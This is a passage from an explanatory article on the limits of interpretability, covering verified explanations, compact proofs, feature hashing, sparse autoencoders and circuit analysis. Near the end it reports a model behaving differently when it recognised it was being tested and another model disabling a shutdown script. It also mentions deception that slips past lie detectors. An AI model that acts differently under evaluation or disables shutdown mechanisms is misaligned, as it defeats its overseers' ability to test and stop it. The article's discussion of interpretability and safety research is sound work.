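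Some of the largest networks explained this way are image classifiers tested by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their explanations guarantee less than the sufficient reasons described so far, because the pixels outside the explanation can change only by a limited amount. For handwritten digits, images of 784 pixels, the results were:

| Units with a nonlinear step | Allowed change per pixel | Average pixels in the explanation | Average time per image |
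|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The times aren't strictly comparable because the allowed changes differ, and the last row averages only three images. The two larger networks were also specially trained to resist small changes. The largest has 17.2 million learned numbers, while Gemma 3 27B, the language model mentioned with probes, has more than 1,500 times as many.

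On the larger networks, the verifier had a limit of 60 seconds per question and often ran out of time. Earlier methods kept a pixel in the explanation whenever this happened. On the largest network, that approach took about four hours per digit and more than seven hours per colour photograph, and every pixel in the resulting explanations was there only because the verifier had timed out.

The method of De Palma and colleagues marks such pixels as "unknown" and lets them vary in later tests. This makes it easier to show that a pixel matters by finding a changed image that the network classifies differently. On the largest network, the method found such images for an average of 207 of the 457 pixels in a digit's explanation and left the other 250 or so unknown.

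A proof for a large language model would need a different definition of a small change than a proof for an image classifier, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while making a pixel slightly darker leaves an image recognisable.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

Hardness results describe the worst case among all models of a kind, so a particular model may be easier to explain. The tree that matches the five-word filter is small enough to explain by hand, even though the general problem for trees is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

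Limiting the length of an explanation also limits the search. For a 200-word message, testing every deletion of up to three words takes about 1.3 million runs of the model. If none of them changes the verdict, changing it by deletion requires removing at least four words. This result is exact for any kind of model. Testing additions takes more runs, since there are about 2.4 billion ways to choose just two words from a vocabulary of 70,000.

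An explanation that is easy to compute may still be useless to a reader, such as the sufficient reason of 99 facts. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that ease of computation is the right definition of interpretability.

Approximation can greatly reduce the computation. In the example message, the exact Shapley value of "winner" for the probability is 39.7 percentage points, averaged over all 24 orders of the words. An estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 1.7 points, and one from 10,000 orders by about 0.17. Sampling also works for long messages, which have too many orders to go through, but the estimate may rank two words wrongly if their values are nearly equal.

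Accepting near certainty instead of certainty doesn't always make an exact explanation easier to find, because it still requires computing the probability that the decision holds. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that, for classifiers written as a certain kind of logical formula, finding probabilistic sufficient reasons is at least as hard as any problem in a class that combines searching with counting.

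Sampling avoids the exact count but can miss rare exceptions. Suppose an administrator tests 10,000 random messages that contain "winner" and "free", and a neural filter rejects them all. She can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such messages would get through. If only one in a billion gets through, her test will almost certainly miss the exceptions, but a spammer who can query the filter may search for them.

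## What else limits explanation as models grow?

Large models wouldn't be easy to explain even if a computer could instantly find the smallest sufficient reason for any network's decision. Someone would still have to read the explanation, understand what its parts mean and find out what it leaves out. Spam filters have the same problems in a milder form.

### Shorter explanations are less accurate

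Suppose a reader gets the five-word filter's prior and threshold but only its largest weights, ignoring their signs when ranking them, and predicts the verdict on each of the 32 possible messages:

| Weights the reader has | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| winner | 24 of 32 |
| winner, meeting | 24 of 32 |
| winner, meeting, free | 28 of 32 |
| winner, meeting, free, click | 30 of 32 |
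| all five | 32 of 32 |

Someone who always guessed "reject" would get 22 right. Once they know the weight of "winner", learning the weight of "meeting" doesn't change their predictions, because "winner" outweighs "meeting".

A classifier with five weights can be explained by listing them all, but explanations of larger classifiers have to be shortened, which can make them less accurate. A decision tree built to imitate Martens and Provost's web page classifier had 327 nodes and still matched only 87% of the classifier's decisions.

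Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off in small neural networks. They judge an explanation by whether it helps to prove, with little computation, that a network is accurate. Without understanding the network, the only way to prove this is to run it on every input. Someone who understands how it works can skip many inputs, but has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation therefore leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee of accuracy.

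Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. They found that the networks all work in much the same way. Each network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to.

They then wrote 102 kinds of proof. Three of them show the trade-off:

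| What the proof checks | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of similar inputs, assuming the worst case in each | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because, in networks of this type, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee a correct answer on a more varied one. It needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is 25 points lower than the second's. It also uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with some of their inputs. Without that fact, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%, so a better explanation can strengthen the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

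Gross and colleagues identify small unexplained errors as a main obstacle to shorter proofs. For example, rounding the weights of a 70,000-word filter to one decimal place changes each weight by at most 0.05. In a message with 200 different words, these errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.4. But a proof that uses only the maximum size of each error has to allow for a total of 10, which is enough to change almost any verdict.

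The allowance can grow much faster in a network with many layers. Suppose each layer introduces an error of up to 0.01 and can double any error it receives. The allowance after layer n is then

εₙ = 2εₙ₋₁ + 0.01,

which comes to 10.23 after ten layers, about a thousand times the error of a single layer. The real error may be tiny, but proving that requires knowing why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of this that a person could understand.

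Later studies used such proofs to compare explanations. Researchers had proposed two algorithms to explain how trained networks combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging four objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for a part of another small network that earlier researchers had left unexplained.

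Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general procedure that builds a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The procedure gives meaningful guarantees for some single layers, but the errors are still too large for it to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

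### Parts without names

Every weight in the 70,000-word filter belongs to a word, but some larger filters don't store the words. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) describes work at Yahoo with 3.2 million emails that contained 40 million different words. Many words in such mail are deliberate misspellings. Dropping rare words would save memory, but spammers could then get past the filter by misspelling the words that identify their mail as spam.

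Feature hashing keeps the rare words and discards the vocabulary instead. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns any piece of text into a number, here the number of a bucket. A second hash function gives each word a sign, plus or minus. A bucket's value for a message is

value = sum of (sign × count) over the message's words in that bucket,

and the filter learns one weight per bucket. The signs make a collision, in which two words share a bucket, as likely to lower a total as to raise it, so the errors cancel on average.

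Suppose "winner" and "meeting" share a bucket in a hashed version of the five-word filter, with a plus for "winner" and a minus for "meeting". A bucket weight of 2.54 would be a compromise. "Winner" alone would add 2.54 instead of 3.00, and "meeting" alone would subtract 2.54 instead of 2.08. But the example message contains both words, so the bucket's value is zero and its weight makes no difference. The score becomes

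−0.41 + 1.79 + 1.39 = 2.77,

or odds of 16 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. The filter still rejects the message, but the list of contributions now shows only the prior, "free" and "click". The strongest evidence for spam and the strongest evidence against it have both disappeared, even though the list is faithful to the hashed filter.

Collisions did little harm to accuracy. Weinberger and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter misfiled 1% of legitimate mail as spam. The filter then caught as much spam with 4.2 million buckets, or nearly ten words per bucket, as it did with 67 million, more than one for each of the 40 million words. Most of the words were probably rare, so two common words seldom shared a bucket.

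They then added a personal copy of every word for each of the 433,167 users. This made about 16 trillion possible features, which they put into the same 4.2 million buckets. The change reduced the spam that reached users by 30% on average, but each bucket now stood for nearly four million possible combinations of word and user.

A program can still name the words behind a single decision by hashing the message's words again and noting which bucket each one falls into. In a message with 200 different words and 4.2 million buckets, the chance that any two of them collide is about 0.5%. But a global explanation would need the list of 40 million words that hashing was meant to avoid storing. Even with that list, nobody could tell from a bucket's weight which of its words had influenced it in training.

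The internal features of a neural network do not come with names, and the labels given to them may be wrong. It is hard to measure how good these labels are because most features are rarely active. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average feature is active on about eight tokens in a million. Suppose a label correctly predicts all eight but also wrongly predicts activity on one token in a thousand. Its predictions are correct for about 99.9% of all tokens, but the feature is inactive on more than 99% of the tokens where the label predicts activity.

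Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse networks, proposes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would use the labels to predict the features' activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and check whether the network still performed as well. Gao says that every existing technique currently scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of interpretability that researchers can devise. Rough labels can still help an engineer decide where to look, but nobody should treat them as a substitute for the network.

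### What the features leave out

A mail program that shows only "winner" and "free" for the example message leaves out contributions totalling −1.10. It can print that remainder as "everything else", which a reader can open to see the prior, "click" and "meeting". A sparse autoencoder also leaves a remainder, the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct. Researchers can measure the size of this remainder, but it contains no labelled items.

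A common measure of how much the rebuilt activations preserve is

share recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_model) / (L_removed − L_model).

Each L is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. L_model is the loss of the unchanged model, L_rebuilt is the loss with rebuilt activations, and L_removed is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the share recovered is 0.95. A share this high can still leave the model noticeably worse, because the comparison is with a model that has lost the whole layer. Here the loss rises by 0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct next token only about two thirds of the probability it gave before.

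*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports this measure for each layer of a small language model that writes children's stories. The share recovered fell from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so a good result in one layer is weak evidence about the others. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features and took less than three hours to train, so a larger one might do better.

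The study also found a conflict between coverage and simplicity. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at each of the network's units supplied, on average, only 30% of the unit's total input from features. In the middle layer, keeping only that feature at each unit preserved 10% of what the full set recovered. An extra training penalty on the weaker features raised this to 63%. But with a penalty five times larger, the full set recovered only half as much as it had without a penalty.

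Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team later reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the method still worked on the largest models and that new designs reduced the error. But the researchers didn't know what the improvement meant, because eliminating the error seemed unrealistic and they couldn't say how small it had to be for any particular use.

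An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If an autoencoder rebuilt the activations perfectly for 999 of 1,000 messages but missed everything important about the other one, the average would still look excellent. For a spam filter, that one message might use a new disguise, like the scrambled letters that nobody could trace through Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The hours it takes

To find out why each weight in the 70,000-word filter has its value, an engineer could read the training messages that contain each word. At ten minutes per word, this would take about 11,700 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, and the filter would have learned new weights long before she finished. In practice, she would investigate only the words that caused trouble. In a neural network, it would take work even to find the parts to investigate.

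Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried to explain one narrow skill in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion learned numbers. They studied how it gets from the answer to a multiple-choice question to the right letter, A, B, C or D, but not how it works out the answer. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion learned numbers lacked this skill and chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as by chance, although it did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers.

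The investigation had several stages:

1. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which share the work of attention, and one other block. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each of these 5,200 components directly raised the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the four letters. Just 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.
2. They copied the activations of those 45 components from one question into another with a different correct letter. Chinchilla then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.
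3. They sorted the attention heads by what they attend to. The most interesting group attends to the correct letter and copies it into the answer.
4. They found that these heads could pick out the letter equally well using only three numbers in place of the much longer lists they normally compare.
5. They guessed that the three numbers record an item's place in a list, such as "second", and tested this by changing the questions.

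The guess was only partly right. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the shortened description recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads didn't seem to contribute at all. Two of the 45 components also had much less effect overall than their direct effect suggested, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation.

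The methods therefore worked on a large model, but they only partly explained the last step of one skill. Lieberum and colleagues describe the manual work as "very labor intensive" and recommend automating as much of it as possible.

Changing the model can also reduce the work of explaining it. Gao compares OpenAI's sparse networks with a 2022 study of a grammatical skill in an ordinary language model. The circuit for that skill had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while sparse networks do similarly complex tasks with about half a dozen channels and units, often few enough to understand in a day. But this comparison is between different models.

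Some researchers want AI systems to do the work instead. *Scalable End to End Interpretability* calls for training "specialized, superhuman interpretability assistants". This is a goal, not a measured time saving, and the assistants' explanations would also need checking. Compact proofs could help with the checking, since a program can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. So far, though, they give useful guarantees only for very small models or single layers.

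### Full understanding or useful answers?

Whether these limits are fundamental depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments and long written reasoning.

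The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for a larger goal. Examples include finding a model's hidden goal and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. For the newsgroup classifier, a method would succeed by this standard if it revealed that the classifier relies on "Posting", even if most of the other features remained unexplained.

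*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly had a failure rate of 0% on the company's tests for misbehaviour, because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, which raised the failure rate to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of the model to do this, and Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple change worked better than more complex methods.

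The researchers didn't always need to look inside the model. While working through a series of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied.

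The team acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector might catch only models that write "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such admissions but fail to catch careful deception. Orgad, Barez and colleagues nevertheless favour a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

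Gao defends the older aim of understanding networks fully. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future models to be very different from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Besides his test for labels, he would count a circuit as a success if it could account for a behaviour under strict tests without making the model perform worse. He wants to start with an interpretable version of GPT-1, a small, early language model, and apply what researchers learn to larger models. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

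Opinions differ widely on whether interpretability will succeed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in saying so. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind changed course, considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead".

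The best objection to Gao's aim, from a reply to his essay, is that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer. That can't happen in the five-word filter, because its score is just a sum. But when a researcher switches off one component of a large network, others may compensate, so even a careful experiment can be misleading.

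Automation may reduce the hours and could improve the labels and coverage, but it won't let a person read more. If an AI system held the complete explanation and answered questions about it, the explanation could still pass Gao's tests, since a program can run them. But it would not meet the standard the reply considers, in which a person can answer any question about the model without relying on another system.

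The Alignment Research Center accepts that people may not be able to read a full explanation. The center considers an explanation successful if it allows an accurate estimate of the model's performance from the weights, using no more computation than testing the model on random inputs. The five-word filter easily meets this standard. If words occur independently with the probabilities in its table, adding up the probabilities of the rejected combinations shows that the filter rejects 9.5% of legitimate mail. An estimate from 86,000 random messages would still typically be off by 0.1 percentage points.

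Even very small neural networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 learned numbers. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 and finds the second-largest of three numbers. Another network, with 432 learned numbers, does the same for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what a few of its 16 units compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to separate like this. The researchers couldn't use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy adequately, and they say that an estimate matching random testing on this network would be a major breakthrough.

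*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has since made some progress on a different kind of network. It describes a method that calculates how a network's weights transform the whole range of possible inputs, which is more efficient than random testing on wide networks. It conjectures that calculations of this kind could match any other way of estimating what a network does, given enough information about how the network's weights were produced. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. But the experiments used untrained networks with random weights, so they don't show that the method would work on the trained network with 432.
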